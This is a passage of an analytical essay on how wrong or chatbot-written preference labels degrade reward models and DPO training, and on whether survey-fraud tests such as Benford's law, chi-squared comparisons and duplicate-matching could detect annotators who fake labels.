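Several of these experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's judgments as correct, corrupted some of them, and trained a smaller model on the result. They then measured the trained model's win rate, which is how often its responses beat the untrained model's. With fewer than 30% of labels wrong, each extra ten points of error lowered the win rate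 by less than ten points. Above 40%, each extra ten points lowered it by 20 or 30 points, though training still helped slightly at 45%.

Real datasets may already be near the steep part of that curve. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Those figures include honest differences of taste. If 30% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, replacing half of all its labels with random clicks raises the share of wrong labels to 40%.

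In *ROPO* (2024), reversing 20% of labels cut DPO's win rate by as much as 14.4%. The paper's own method, which is designed for noisy labels, lost at most 2.4%.

Reversed labels can weaken a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. The average gap between the rewards for better and worse responses halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger, which is equivalent to 33% and 65% of the labels being random clicks. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few quality checks would detect.

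Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 chatbot responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with an undamaged model. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, but the damaged model's scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The damaged model relied partly on length, and the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

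Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared two kinds of error in graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better". They either replaced labels at random or moved them one step up or down the scale with equal probability. They scored the trained reward models on RewardBench, which tests how often a model ranks the better response higher.

| Share of labels altered | Replaced at random | Moved one step |
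|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

The reward model still scored 0.722 when three quarters of its labels were random, because random errors roughly cancel out and the genuine labels don't. Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-step moves "systematic", but these also cancel out, since half go up and half go down. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when every error favours the same kind of response.

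*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mathematically analyzes a related kind of training, in which automated tests score the responses. If each set of scores is reversed with probability $f$, the average learning signal is multiplied by $1-2f$, so it weakens but keeps its direction as long as $f$ is below a half. According to the paper, this result is specific to that reversal rule and does not hold for errors in general.

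### Errors that favour one kind of response

Fewer experiments have tested errors that follow a pattern, and their results are more worrying. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, once for the pairs with the clearest winner and once for the closest pairs. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. In the smaller model, reversing the close pairs changed 40% of preferences, almost as many as the 44% changed by reversing half of all labels at random. Annotators are probably most tempted to consult a chatbot when the choice is difficult, so machine-written labels may be concentrated on the close pairs.

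Gao and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Two of their three kinds of noise also fell mostly on close pairs, but neither did significantly more harm than random reversals at the same rate. This is probably because their errors on close pairs were still partly random, whereas Wu reversed all of the closest 30% of pairs, which consistently taught the model the opposite of the original labels.

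*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a bias that a careless annotator might have by reversing labels to favour shorter responses. Once 20% of labels were reversed this way, a DPO variant built to withstand noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO, because the variant is designed for a different kind of noise. The performance of the paper's own method declined more gradually.

Software can correct some wrong labels during training, mainly the obvious ones. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), one setting of the method corrected 85% of the most clearly wrong reversed labels, but only 27% of the least clearly wrong. A competent chatbot will make few obvious mistakes, so its wrong labels are more likely to be the kind that is harder to correct.

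### The case that machine-written labels are harmless

A chatbot's labels may well be better than a tired annotator's, and many developers use them openly. Even Bredl and colleagues grant that fabricated survey data would hardly be a problem if fakers could make it realistic.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the strongest example on this side. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million, far more than people could have checked. In the first stage, human annotators verified a "gold" set of labels using search engines and LLMs. LLMs then labelled further pairs, guided by similar examples from the gold set. A reward model learned from the machine labels, and its mistakes on the gold set determined which pairs the LLMs labelled next. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the second stage filtered and relabelled the rest without human annotators.

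The largest reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, scored 73.8. A reward model trained mostly on machine-written labels can therefore perform very well.

The developers also tested what each part of the first round contributed. Having LLMs curate the data without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. They ran these tests in 2025, and LLMs have become much better judges since, so the gap may now be smaller.

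Another comparison favours LLM assistance. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their curation added 0.4 points. It added 1.1 when they also had LLM-written notes on what to look for, and 3.2 when they followed the full procedure with search engines and LLMs. Annotators can therefore use a chatbot and still label well, but the rules here forbade them to rely on it entirely, and they remained responsible for the final judgment.

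### What changes when the buyer doesn't know

Skywork's developers knew which labels came from machines. They chose the LLMs, combined several models' judgments, randomized the order of the responses, and checked the resulting reward model against labels that people had verified. A buyer who unknowingly receives machine-written labels can do none of this. If the same annotators also label the test set, the reward model's apparent agreement with people will partly be agreement with a chatbot. Wu found that statistical tests could detect when as few as 10% of labels were reversed, but the tests required a clean dataset for comparison or several trained models.

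Undisclosed machine labels also make agreement less informative. Buyers pay several people to judge the same pair because their mistakes should be largely independent. If $n$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have been expected to produce fewer than one such case.

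Using better chatbots, or chatbots from different companies, doesn't solve this. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more correlation among accurate models.

Filters that select for agreement, such as NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest scores, can increase the share of faked labels in a dataset. Suppose three of five annotators paste a pair into chatbots that make the same mistake, and all three submit −2, while the two honest annotators give +1 and +2. The filter would keep the three machine-written scores and discard both human ones, and measured agreement between annotators would rise.

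A machine-written label also reflects the preferences of the model that produced it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of a response had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with those of people. On pairs where such features determine the choice, $p$ and $q$ can fall on opposite sides of 0.5, as they do in the example where A loses. This can happen on one kind of pair even if the chatbot agrees with people most of the time.

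Faked labels can understate minority preferences even when the chatbot picks the response most people prefer. In the last row of the first table, the right response still wins, but support for B falls from 30% to 20%. A developer that wanted to know how people differ would get a distorted result.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, offer indirect evidence that chatbots are poor substitutes for less typical annotators. They used PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. Before preference training, models' internal activations differed noticeably between the responses people chose and those they rejected, but after training the difference was much smaller or gone. The models were small, and activations aren't labels, so this doesn't show how often a leading chatbot would misjudge such people's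 preferences.

Faked labels are most serious when a developer recruits particular people to correct a known bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models' bias against African American Language, notes that little is known about who labels most reward datasets. A developer might respond by hiring speakers of the dialect. If those annotators submitted a chatbot's judgments instead of their own, the developer could be paying for labels that reinforce the bias it was trying to remove.

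The buyer also overpays, even when the machine-written labels are accurate. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on 500 labels from HH-RLHF, used it to label 50,000 more pairs, and trained chatbots on those pairs with DPO. These chatbots did better than ones trained on 1,000 of the original human labels but worse than ones trained on 2,500. In this experiment, a buyer who paid human rates for all 50,000 labels would have got the value of 2,500 human labels at most. The gap would often be smaller, because the classifier was much cruder than a modern chatbot and DPO performed worst with noisy labels among the methods they tried.

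## Digit tests and duplicate tests: the probability behind them

Faked data sometimes contains patterns that a vendor can find without any record of how annotators worked. Digit tests compare how often each digit appears in an interviewer's recorded numbers with how often it appears in real data. Duplicate tests look for two sets of answers that are too similar. Both require some idea of what real data looks like, which is harder to get for preference labels than for incomes or crop yields.

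### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, such as town populations or company accounts, far more values begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the probability that a number's first nonzero digit is $d$:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

In a dataset that follows Benford's law, about 30.1% of the numbers should begin with 1, 17.6% with 2, and only 4.6% with 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) recounts that the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881 because the early pages of logarithm tables were more worn than the rest. The physicist Frank Benford confirmed it on more than 20 datasets in 1938.

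The pattern arises when numbers vary by ratios. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population begins with 2, but a town of 9,000 needs to grow by only 11% before its population begins with 1 again. If towns grow at a steady percentage, their populations begin with 1 for much longer than they begin with 9. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from $d$ to $d+1$ is $\log_{10}((d+1)/d)$, which is the formula above. Berger and Hill (2010) state in *Fundamental Flaws in Feller's Classical Derivation of Benford's Law* that a set of positive numbers follows the law if and only if the part of $\log_{10} x$ after the decimal point is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

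Berger and Hill show that a wide spread doesn't guarantee that a set of numbers follows Benford's law, although this is a common explanation of the law. If every whole number from 1 to 20,000 is equally likely, about 56% of them begin with 1, and extending the range to 2 million leaves that share almost unchanged. A wide spread on the logarithmic scale doesn't guarantee it either. If $\log_{10} x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the numbers follow the law perfectly, but if it is uniform between 0 and 1.5, about 40% begin with 1.

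*Benford's law in the Gaia universe* (2020), which applies the law to star catalogues, gives the practical rule that data should follow the law if they have no cut-offs and are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten. Mixing data from different distributions also helps. Hill proved in 1995 that if someone picks many distributions at random and samples from each, the first digits of the combined sample approach Benford's law. Judge and Schechter (2007), in *Detecting Problems in Survey Data using Benford's Law*, give an example from the Canadian stock exchange. Six months of daily prices for a single fund might not follow the law, because they all lie close together, but the prices of 500 stocks over the same period follow it almost perfectly.

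To test an interviewer's data, an analyst counts the first digits and compares them with the counts that Benford's law predicts. The usual measure is the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared gaps after dividing each by its expected count:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here $O_i$ is the observed count for digit $i$ and $E_i$ is the expected count. With nine digits the test has eight degrees of freedom, because the ninth count follows from the total and the other eight. If the data follows Benford's law, the statistic exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time.

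Judge and Schechter tested 1,632 crop quantities that farmers in Paraguay reported in 2002 against Benford's law. The data from all three interviewers failed, with statistics of 28, 38 and 68. Too many quantities began with 5 (12.9%, against a predicted 7.9%) and too few with 4 or 6. Judge and Schechter think the farmers were rounding, since someone unsure of the harvest is more likely to report 500 kilos of corn than 422. The excess of fives was just as large in the interviews that the lead researcher attended, so it is unlikely that the interviewers caused it by inventing answers. The farmers' land holdings, which they probably knew more exactly, fitted the law well.

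A Benford's law test can find real fraud in a survey that collects many exact amounts, as *Benford's Law as an Instrument for Fraud Detection in Surveys* (2011) reports for a German household panel. Opinion surveys seldom collect such amounts. In *How Worried Should We Be?*, Castorena, Cohen and colleagues (2023) did not try Benford's law on a Venezuelan survey with hundreds of fabricated interviews, because the survey had very few continuous variables.

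### Which labelling data could follow it

Benford's law predicts that 30% of numbers begin with a digit from 5 to 9, but no label can on a preference scale from 0 (the first response is much better) to 4 (the second is much better), with 2 for about equal. A label of 0 also has no first nonzero digit. With at least 37 nonzero labels, the test statistic will exceed the cutoff of 15.5 whichever scores the annotator chose, so the test would flag every honest annotator who gave that many. Judge and Schechter exclude categorical data for this reason, and these labels are categorical because the numbers only name the options and the vendor could have used letters instead.

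Most of the other numbers in a labelling project have limits. NVIDIA asked for justifications of 10 to 50 words, and a word count in that range can't begin with 6, 7, 8 or 9. Ratings out of 100 cover too narrow a range, and people favour multiples of five and ten.

Open numerical estimates are the best candidates for a digit test. If a task asks annotators to estimate the cost of a bridge, the population of a district and the weight of a ship, the true answers cover many powers of ten and come from many distributions. But the annotators are estimating, like the Paraguayan farmers, so even their honest answers will probably include too many fives.

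Estimates that an annotator copies from a chatbot may fit Benford's law even better. Shao and colleagues found that the digits in a 22-terabyte collection of training text closely match the law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often, and the models produced too many small digits. Mistral-7B often produced the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, instead of the correct 10%. The first incorrect digits in its wrong answers closely followed Benford's law. These models were small and are now old, and they were tested on arithmetic rather than estimation. Still, a vendor has little reason to expect the digits in a chatbot's invented numbers to depart from Benford's law.

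### Comparing an annotator with the pool

The chi-squared statistic doesn't need Benford's law. A vendor can replace the law's predictions with the distribution of everyone else's labels on similar tasks. Suppose that an annotator has given 200 labels on the scale from 0 to 4, and that the other annotators' scores divide 20%, 25%, 15%, 25% and 15%. Those shares of 200 are the expected counts in this hypothetical example:

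| Score | Expected | Observed | Contribution to $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 44 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 62 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 50 | 62 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 30 | 26 | 0.5 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 25.9 |

Five scores give four degrees of freedom, so the 5% cutoff is 9.5. An annotator who drew labels at random from the pool would reach 25.9 about once in 30,000 tries. A vendor that tests 1,000 honest annotators at the 5% level will flag about 50 of them by chance, so it should use a stricter cutoff. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 raises the cutoff to about 25.0, which this annotator's 25.9 still exceeds.

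Almost three quarters of the total comes from the middle row. The annotator rated the responses "about equal" six times, where the pool would have done so 30 times. Someone who pastes each pair into a chatbot and asks which response is better might well produce these counts, because that question prompts the chatbot to name a winner. An honest annotator who dislikes ties and always looks for some small difference might produce them too.

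If both kinds of annotator produce the same distribution, the statistic can't distinguish them, however large it is. Suppose a vendor's 1,000 annotators include 50 who are honest and decisive and 20 who use a chatbot in this way. The test flags both groups at the same rate, so about 71% of the people it flags for avoiding ties are honest. One in 30,000 is the chance that a typical annotator would produce such counts, but it is easy to misread as the chance that this annotator is innocent.

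The test can also rank people in the wrong order. An annotator who clicks at random and happens to give each score 40 times gets a statistic of 10.7, while the decisive annotator who reads everything gets 25.9. A cheat who knows the pool's distribution can get an even lower statistic by choosing scores at random in those proportions, because the test uses only the total for each score, not which pairs received it.

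The test's result depends heavily on the number of labels. With the same proportions but only 40 labels, the statistic falls to 5.2 and the test flags nobody. NVIDIA's published comparisons average only 20 to 30 labels per person. With very large samples, the test rejects data for deviations too small to matter, as *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) notes in an analysis of model weights. If an annotator scores 13% of pairs as 2 instead of 15%, and 27% as 3 instead of 25%, the statistic will on average exceed the 5% cutoff after about 1,300 labels. Judge and Schechter therefore also report measures of distance that don't grow with the sample, such as the largest gap between an observed and a predicted share.

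The calculation also assumes that the labels are independent, but they often aren't, because an annotator may get a batch of similar prompts or several pairs of responses to the same prompt. *Inferential Methods to Identify Possible Interviewer Fraud Using Leading Digit Preference Patterns* (Cho, Eltinge and Swanson, 2003) covers the same problem in surveys, where an interviewer's respondents may live close together. It considers a correction that the statisticians Rao and Scott proposed in 1981. The simplest form of the correction divides the test statistic by the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. If that factor is 3, the 25.9 in the example becomes 8.6, which is below the 5% cutoff.

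NVIDIA's two vendors had quite different distributions, so a vendor should compare each annotator with a pool of colleagues who had the same instructions and similar tasks. The pool should exclude the annotator's own labels, because a very prolific annotator would otherwise shift the distribution they are compared with. Neither step helps if chatbot use is common, because the pool's distribution then partly reflects the chatbot and honest annotators start to look unusual.

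### Interviews that match too well

A digit test will usually miss an interview copied from a real one, because the copied digits come from real answers. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, point out that copying also preserves the relationships between answers, which are hard to invent. A search for exact duplicates will catch unaltered copies, but a fabricator can evade it by changing a few answers in each copy.

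Exact duplicates are strong evidence when a questionnaire is long. Powałko (2019), in *Detection of duplicates in the Survey Data Recycling project*, calculates that a survey with 30 independent yes-or-no questions has a 1% chance of containing at least one duplicate by coincidence when it reaches 4,646 interviews. With 40 questions, the number rises to about 148,000. Slomczynski, Powalko and Krauze (2017), in *Non-unique Records in International Survey Projects*, searched 1,721 national surveys with 2.3 million respondents and found 5,893 duplicated records, all in 162 of the surveys.

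Kuriakose and Robbins also wanted to catch near duplicates. Their program, percentmatch, compares each respondent with every other respondent in the survey and records the highest share of identical answers. If Anna gives the same answers as Ben to 75% of the questions and as Carla to 25%, Anna's score is 75%. They consider a score above 85% suspicious, and they think a survey probably contains falsified data if more than 5% of respondents score that high.

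*Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016) describes in detail the simulations that produced the 85% figure. Kuriakose and Robbins generated 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, and apparently made both answers equally likely. The average score was 66%, and no score exceeded 85%. Two people who answer 100 questions by flipping coins match on 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Each respondent has 999 possible partners, and the closest usually matches on about 66 questions, a little over three standard deviations above average. A match on 86 would be more than seven standard deviations above average.

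Adding correlations between the questions raised the average score, but still no score exceeded 85%. Kuriakose and Robbins then checked two respected American surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey. Across all waves with at least 100 questions, only 35 respondents scored above 85%, fewer than one in 2,000.

Kuriakose and Robbins next ran the program on 1,008 national surveys from international projects. According to Blasius and Sausen, in *Detecting Fabricated Interviews Using the Hamming Distance*, about 36% of the surveys had no respondents above the threshold, 47% had up to 5% of respondents above it, 7% had between 5% and 10%, and 10% had more. The last two groups make up the "nearly one in five" that Kuriakose and Robbins reported. Such surveys were more common in poorer countries. According to Robbins (2018), in *New Frontiers in Detecting Data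 Fabrication*, about 26% of surveys outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had at least 5% of respondents above the threshold, compared with 4% of those inside it.

### Pew's reply

The Pew Research Center, whose international surveys were among those tested, disagreed strongly. Its president, Dimock, called the one-in-five claim untrue in *Data Quality Deserves an Honest Discussion*. Simmons and colleagues, who worked at Pew, made the technical case against it in their paper.

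They objected mainly to the coin-flip assumption. Most surveys include questions on which a large majority agrees, which makes matches between genuine responses much more likely. Two people with a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions will agree on all of them less than 1% of the time, but they will agree on at least 85 more than 99% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues repeated the simulation but let the share of "yes" answers vary at random from question to question. That raised the average chance that two respondents agree on a question from 50% to 67%. In a survey of 1,000 people with 60 questions, the typical share of respondents above the threshold rose to 15%. With 20 questions it was 91%. Larger samples also produced more matches, because each respondent had more people to match with.

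They then drew random sets of questions and respondents from two real surveys that had passed the test. In the American National Election Study, samples of 1,000 people and 80 questions typically had 25% of respondents above the threshold when every question had two to four possible answers. When they included questions with more possible answers, matches nearly disappeared except in samples with only 20 questions. A Lebanese survey produced more matches than the American one, even with 100 or 120 questions, so the appropriate threshold may differ between countries.

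Supervisors monitored Pew Research Center's American telephone interviews live, so large-scale fabrication is unlikely, yet between 12% and 39% of respondents in four political surveys were above the threshold for near duplicates. In a 41-question survey about religion, the figure was 39% for Mormons, 33% for atheists and 31% for Southern Baptists, but only 1% for Jews. Mormons tend to agree with one another about religion. In a regression on 367 of its international surveys, Pew found more near duplicates where samples were larger and fewer where more questions had at least five possible answers.

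The telephone examples are weaker evidence against the 85% rule than they first appear. Those surveys had about 30 to 50 questions, while the ones Kuriakose and Robbins examined had 75 or more, according to Good Authority's *Can you trust international surveys?* (2016). The samples from the Lebanese and American surveys partly answer this objection because they produced innocent matches with longer questionnaires. They show that the rule can flag honest data, but they don't establish that the flagged international surveys were honest, and Pew didn't examine those surveys individually.

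### Robbins's answer

Robbins answered in *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), an article on the political science site Good Authority. Robbins wrote that the 85% figure was "not a magic number" and suited the kinds of surveys the two had analysed, but not every survey. A flag was a reason to investigate, and in the case of Pew's religion survey, the investigation had found nothing wrong. This is considerably weaker than the claim that one in five surveys probably contains falsified data, although Robbins's 2018 presentation still puts the results under the heading "likely fabrication".

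Robbins pointed to a second prediction that Pew's simulations had not tested. In honest data the scores should follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values and has a single hump with a tail that thins out towards higher scores. If someone has copied interviews and altered a few answers, a second, smaller hump should appear near 100%. An analyst can look for that hump without choosing a threshold, though a close-knit group like the Mormons could also distort the curve.

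The program has found real problems. Robbins reports that one international project discovered it had published the wrong data file, and that the Arab Barometer, which Robbins directs, found a small set of fabricated interviews in one country. According to *Comment on "Don't Get Duped"*, another researcher had told the Arab Barometer about duplicates in its data, and the project investigated, confirmed them and cleaned its files. None of these accounts includes a count of false flags.

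The program can also miss fabrication that doesn't involve copying. When Castorena and colleagues ran it on 420 fabricated interviews from Venezuela, every score was below 85%. The interviewers had invented plausible answers one interview at a time, and the fabricated interviews were only slightly more alike than real ones.

Blasius and Sausen derive their threshold from the data instead of using a fixed one. For every possible pair of respondents, they compute the Hamming distance, which is the number of questions the two answered differently. Their data came from questionnaires that school principals filled in for the international education study PISA 2009. The 17,809 questionnaires form almost 159 million pairs, which differed on an average of 97 of the 202 questions, with a standard deviation of 12. With that many pairs, about 91 would fall five standard deviations or more from the average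 by chance, so they set the limit at six standard deviations.

Blasius and Sausen found 354 pairs of principals whose answers differed on 20 questions or fewer. In every one of these pairs, both principals came from the same country, although most of the 159 million pairs compared were from different countries. Slovenia, the United Arab Emirates and Italy accounted for 290 of the 354. Their probability calculations assume that distances follow a normal curve far into its tail, which is doubtful when answers are correlated. The comparison between countries is more convincing because copying across borders is unlikely, so cross-border pairs show how often close matches arise without copying. Principals in the same country do resemble each other more, but Canada, with 963 principals, had no pair that differed on 30 questions or fewer.

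### Applying the test to annotators

To apply percentmatch to preference labels, a vendor would treat each annotator as a respondent and each comparison as a question. Suppose that 1,000 honest annotators all choose between the same 100 pairs of responses, and that any two of them agree on each pair with a probability of 70%, independently of the other pairs. The number of matches between two annotators then follows a binomial distribution with an average of 70, and the chance of 85 or more is

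$$\sum_{k=85}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{100-k} \approx 0.0004.$$

That is small, but 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs of annotators, so about 200 innocent pairs will match on 85 or more. The result depends heavily on how often honest people agree:

| Agreement on each comparison | Chance of 85 or more matches in 100 | Innocent pairs among 1,000 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0000000000002 | 0 |
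| 60% | 0.00000005 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.0004 | about 200 |
| 80% | 0.13 | about 64,000 |

The first row corresponds to the coin-flip simulation. The last row is close to the nearly 80% agreement that the TaP project measured among human annotators.

Most annotators with innocent matches are people who happened to side with the majority more often than usual. Suppose each annotator has an 82% chance of choosing the more popular response in every pair, so that any two agree 70% of the time. The 200 or so matches then involve roughly 140 annotators, enough to exceed the 5% limit that Kuriakose and Robbins set for a whole survey. A vendor that removed all 140 would lose some of its most conventional annotators.

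Exact duplicates are safer evidence, but only when annotators have labeled many of the same comparisons. Two honest annotators who agree 70% of the time would almost never match on all of 100 shared comparisons. With only 30 shared comparisons, 1,000 such annotators would produce about 11 pairs with identical labels. Powałko's estimate that it takes 4,646 people to reach a 1% chance of a single duplicate assumes that two respondents agree only half the time.

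Annotators on real projects seldom share even 30 comparisons. If NVIDIA had spread its comparisons evenly and at random among its 6,400 annotators, the chance that two particular annotators shared even one would have been at most about 2%. People with the same language or specialism would share more, but probably not many. When the overlap is small, high percentages mean very little, as these figures for honest annotators with 70% agreement show:

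| Comparisons shared | Matches needed for 85% | Chance for an innocent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 11% |
| 50 | 43 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 85 | 0.04% |

A vendor could give everyone the same 100 comparisons, but for 1,000 annotators that means paying for 100,000 labels, nearly as many as in NVIDIA's whole dataset. A graded scale is a cheaper improvement. Two people who prefer the same response will often disagree about whether it is "better" or "slightly better", so exact matches are rarer. Pew found the same effect for questions with more possible answers.

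Chatbot use is harder to detect this way than copying, because two annotators who paste the same comparison into the same chatbot may get different answers. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, and the answer can also change with the wording of the question, the order of the responses or the model version. The annotators may also convert the reply into a score differently, or sometimes overrule it.

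Suppose a chatbot has a usual choice for each of 100 pairs, and two annotators each submit that choice 90% of the time, independently. They then agree on a given pair with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. They have about a one-in-four chance of matching on 85 or more pairs, and practically no chance of an exact duplicate. If each submits the usual choice 95% of the time, the chance of 85 or more matches rises to about 97%, but an exact duplicate remains very unlikely (about one in 20,000).

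Innocent matches would far outnumber matches between chatbot users anyway. TaP found that LLMs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. If 20 of the 1,000 annotators used chatbots and agreed with each other 90% of the time, about 182 of their 190 pairs would match on 85 or more. If the other 980 agreed with each other 80% of the time, more than 60,000 innocent pairs would also reach that threshold.

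Blasius and Sausen's comparison between countries also helps less here. A vendor could check whether annotators in the same office match more often than annotators who have never been in contact, which might expose people who copy from a colleague. It wouldn't expose chatbot users, because strangers can consult the same model. To detect them, a vendor needs the chatbots' own answers to the same comparisons the annotators judged, so that it can measure how much two annotators still agree after accounting for each one's agreement with the chatbots.

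## Response patterns in surveys with confirmed fabricators

Duplicate tests miss an interviewer who invents each answer separately, but the invented answers may still differ from those of real respondents. A falsification indicator is a statistic that measures one such difference, for example how often an interviewer's respondents choose "strongly agree". Researchers have tried these indicators on a few surveys in which they knew some interviewers had cheated.

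### Three falsifiers in a refugee survey

The most detailed test uses the German refugee survey described earlier, in which three of the 98 interviewers were falsifiers. In 2016 the interviewers delivered 4,816 interviews with individuals and 3,554 shorter ones about households. Kosyakova, Olbrich and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Interviewer Falsification in the IAB-BAMF-SOEP Survey of Refugees in Germany*, write that the survey organization reported the first falsifier in December 2017, shortly after the data were released. This was interviewer A, who had invented 289 interviews. Further investigation confirmed the other two, B with 46 interviews and C with 16. The three delivered 351 of the interviews with individuals.

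Schwanhäuser and colleagues calculated 32 indicators for every interviewer, 21 from the interviews with individuals and 11 from the household interviews. Most are based on the assumption that a falsifier wants to finish quickly without attracting attention. Such a falsifier rushes through the questionnaire and gives answers that avoid follow-up questions. For example, an invented respondent who has never had a job doesn't need invented working hours. Falsifiers also avoid typing, so they rarely choose "other, please specify".

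Fabricators keep to the middle of rating scales to avoid attention, because a strong opinion in one answer may contradict another. They answer nearly every closed question, whereas real respondents refuse some, and they are less inclined than real respondents to agree with every statement. They report that respondents agreed to let researchers link their answers to official records, and that the interview went very well. They also leave out telephone numbers and email addresses, which makes it harder to contact respondents again.

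Other indicators depend on what a falsifier can't easily imitate. Invented respondents resemble one another too closely and fit stereotypes too well, and their incomes and working hours include too few round numbers. The first digits of those amounts should also fit Benford's law poorly. Schwanhäuser and colleagues also expected falsifiers to pick the first options in a list more often than real respondents do, and the last ones less often, because a falsifier reads the list on a screen while a respondent hears it read aloud.

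### Summed scores and clusters

No single indicator is reliable enough to justify an accusation, so Schwanhäuser and colleagues combined all 32. Their simplest method adds them up. For interviewer $i$ and indicator $k$, let $x_{ik}$ be the interviewer's value, $\bar{x}_k$ the average over all interviewers and $S_k$ the standard deviation. The summed score is

$$M_i = \sum_{k=1}^{32} s_k\,\frac{x_{ik}-\bar{x}_k}{S_k},$$

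where $s_k$ is $+1$ if high values are suspicious and $-1$ if low values are. Suppose that interviewers record extreme answers 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. An interviewer who records them 10% of the time is two standard deviations below average. Few extreme answers are suspicious, so this adds 2 to the score.

The sum counts some habits more than once. Of the 32 indicators, four measure use of the middle of a scale, four measure use of the extremes, and four measure the length of the interview. An interviewer who is merely quick can therefore get points on four indicators.

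Cluster analysis treats an interviewer's 32 standardized values as coordinates and measures the distance between every two interviewers:

$$d_{jl} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{32}(z_{jk}-z_{lk})^2}$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is interviewer $j$'s standardized value on indicator $k$. Each interviewer starts as a separate group, and the program merges groups until only one is left. Under Ward's linkage, it merges the two groups whose merger adds least to within-group variation. Under single linkage, it merges the two groups with the closest pair of members, so unusual interviewers tend to stay separate until late. The analyst decides where to stop and which groups look suspicious.

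| Method | Falsifiers caught (of 3) | Others flagged (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Ward's linkage, four groups | 3 | 2 |
| Single linkage | 3 | 3 |
| Summed score, 1.75 or 2 standard deviations above average | 3 | 2 |
| Summed score, 2.25 standard deviations above average | 1 | 2 |

These are good results for a survey in which 3% of interviewers cheated. The survey organization would have had to check only the five people on the list, three of whom were falsifiers. The paper reports a miss rate of 40% for the strictest cutoff, but missing two of three falsifiers is a miss rate of 67%. The accuracy (95.9%) and kappa (0.31) in the same column are correct for two misses out of three, so the 40% is probably an error.

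The results depend a good deal on the analyst's choices. Under Ward's linkage, one of the two formal criteria for the number of groups supported two groups, of 68 and 30 interviewers. The smaller group would have contained all three falsifiers and 27 other interviewers. Schwanhäuser and colleagues chose four groups, which the other criterion supported, partly because they expected falsifiers to be a small minority. At the cutoff of two standard deviations, leaving out a single indicator, such as the one for choosing the first options, could also make the summed score miss falsifier A. At 1.75, the score caught all three falsifiers whichever indicator they left out.

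Every interviewer who was wrongly flagged had conducted fewer than five interviews. An average over two interviews varies about four times as much as an average over 32, so one or two unusual respondents can give an honest interviewer an extreme score. In Kosyakova and colleagues' version of the analysis, the two highest scores were 55, for an interviewer with two interviews, and 44, for an interviewer with one. C scored 37 and B scored 30.1. A, who had invented the most interviews, came fifth with 29.5. Excluding interviewers with fewer than five interviews would have removed every false alarm and kept all three falsifiers.

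A vendor could set a similar minimum for annotators, but it would have to be much higher. The refugee questionnaire for individuals had about 450 possible questions, so even C's 16 interviews probably contained thousands of answers. An annotator with 25 labels has given only 25 scores and perhaps 25 short comments.

### How far the refugee survey supports the method

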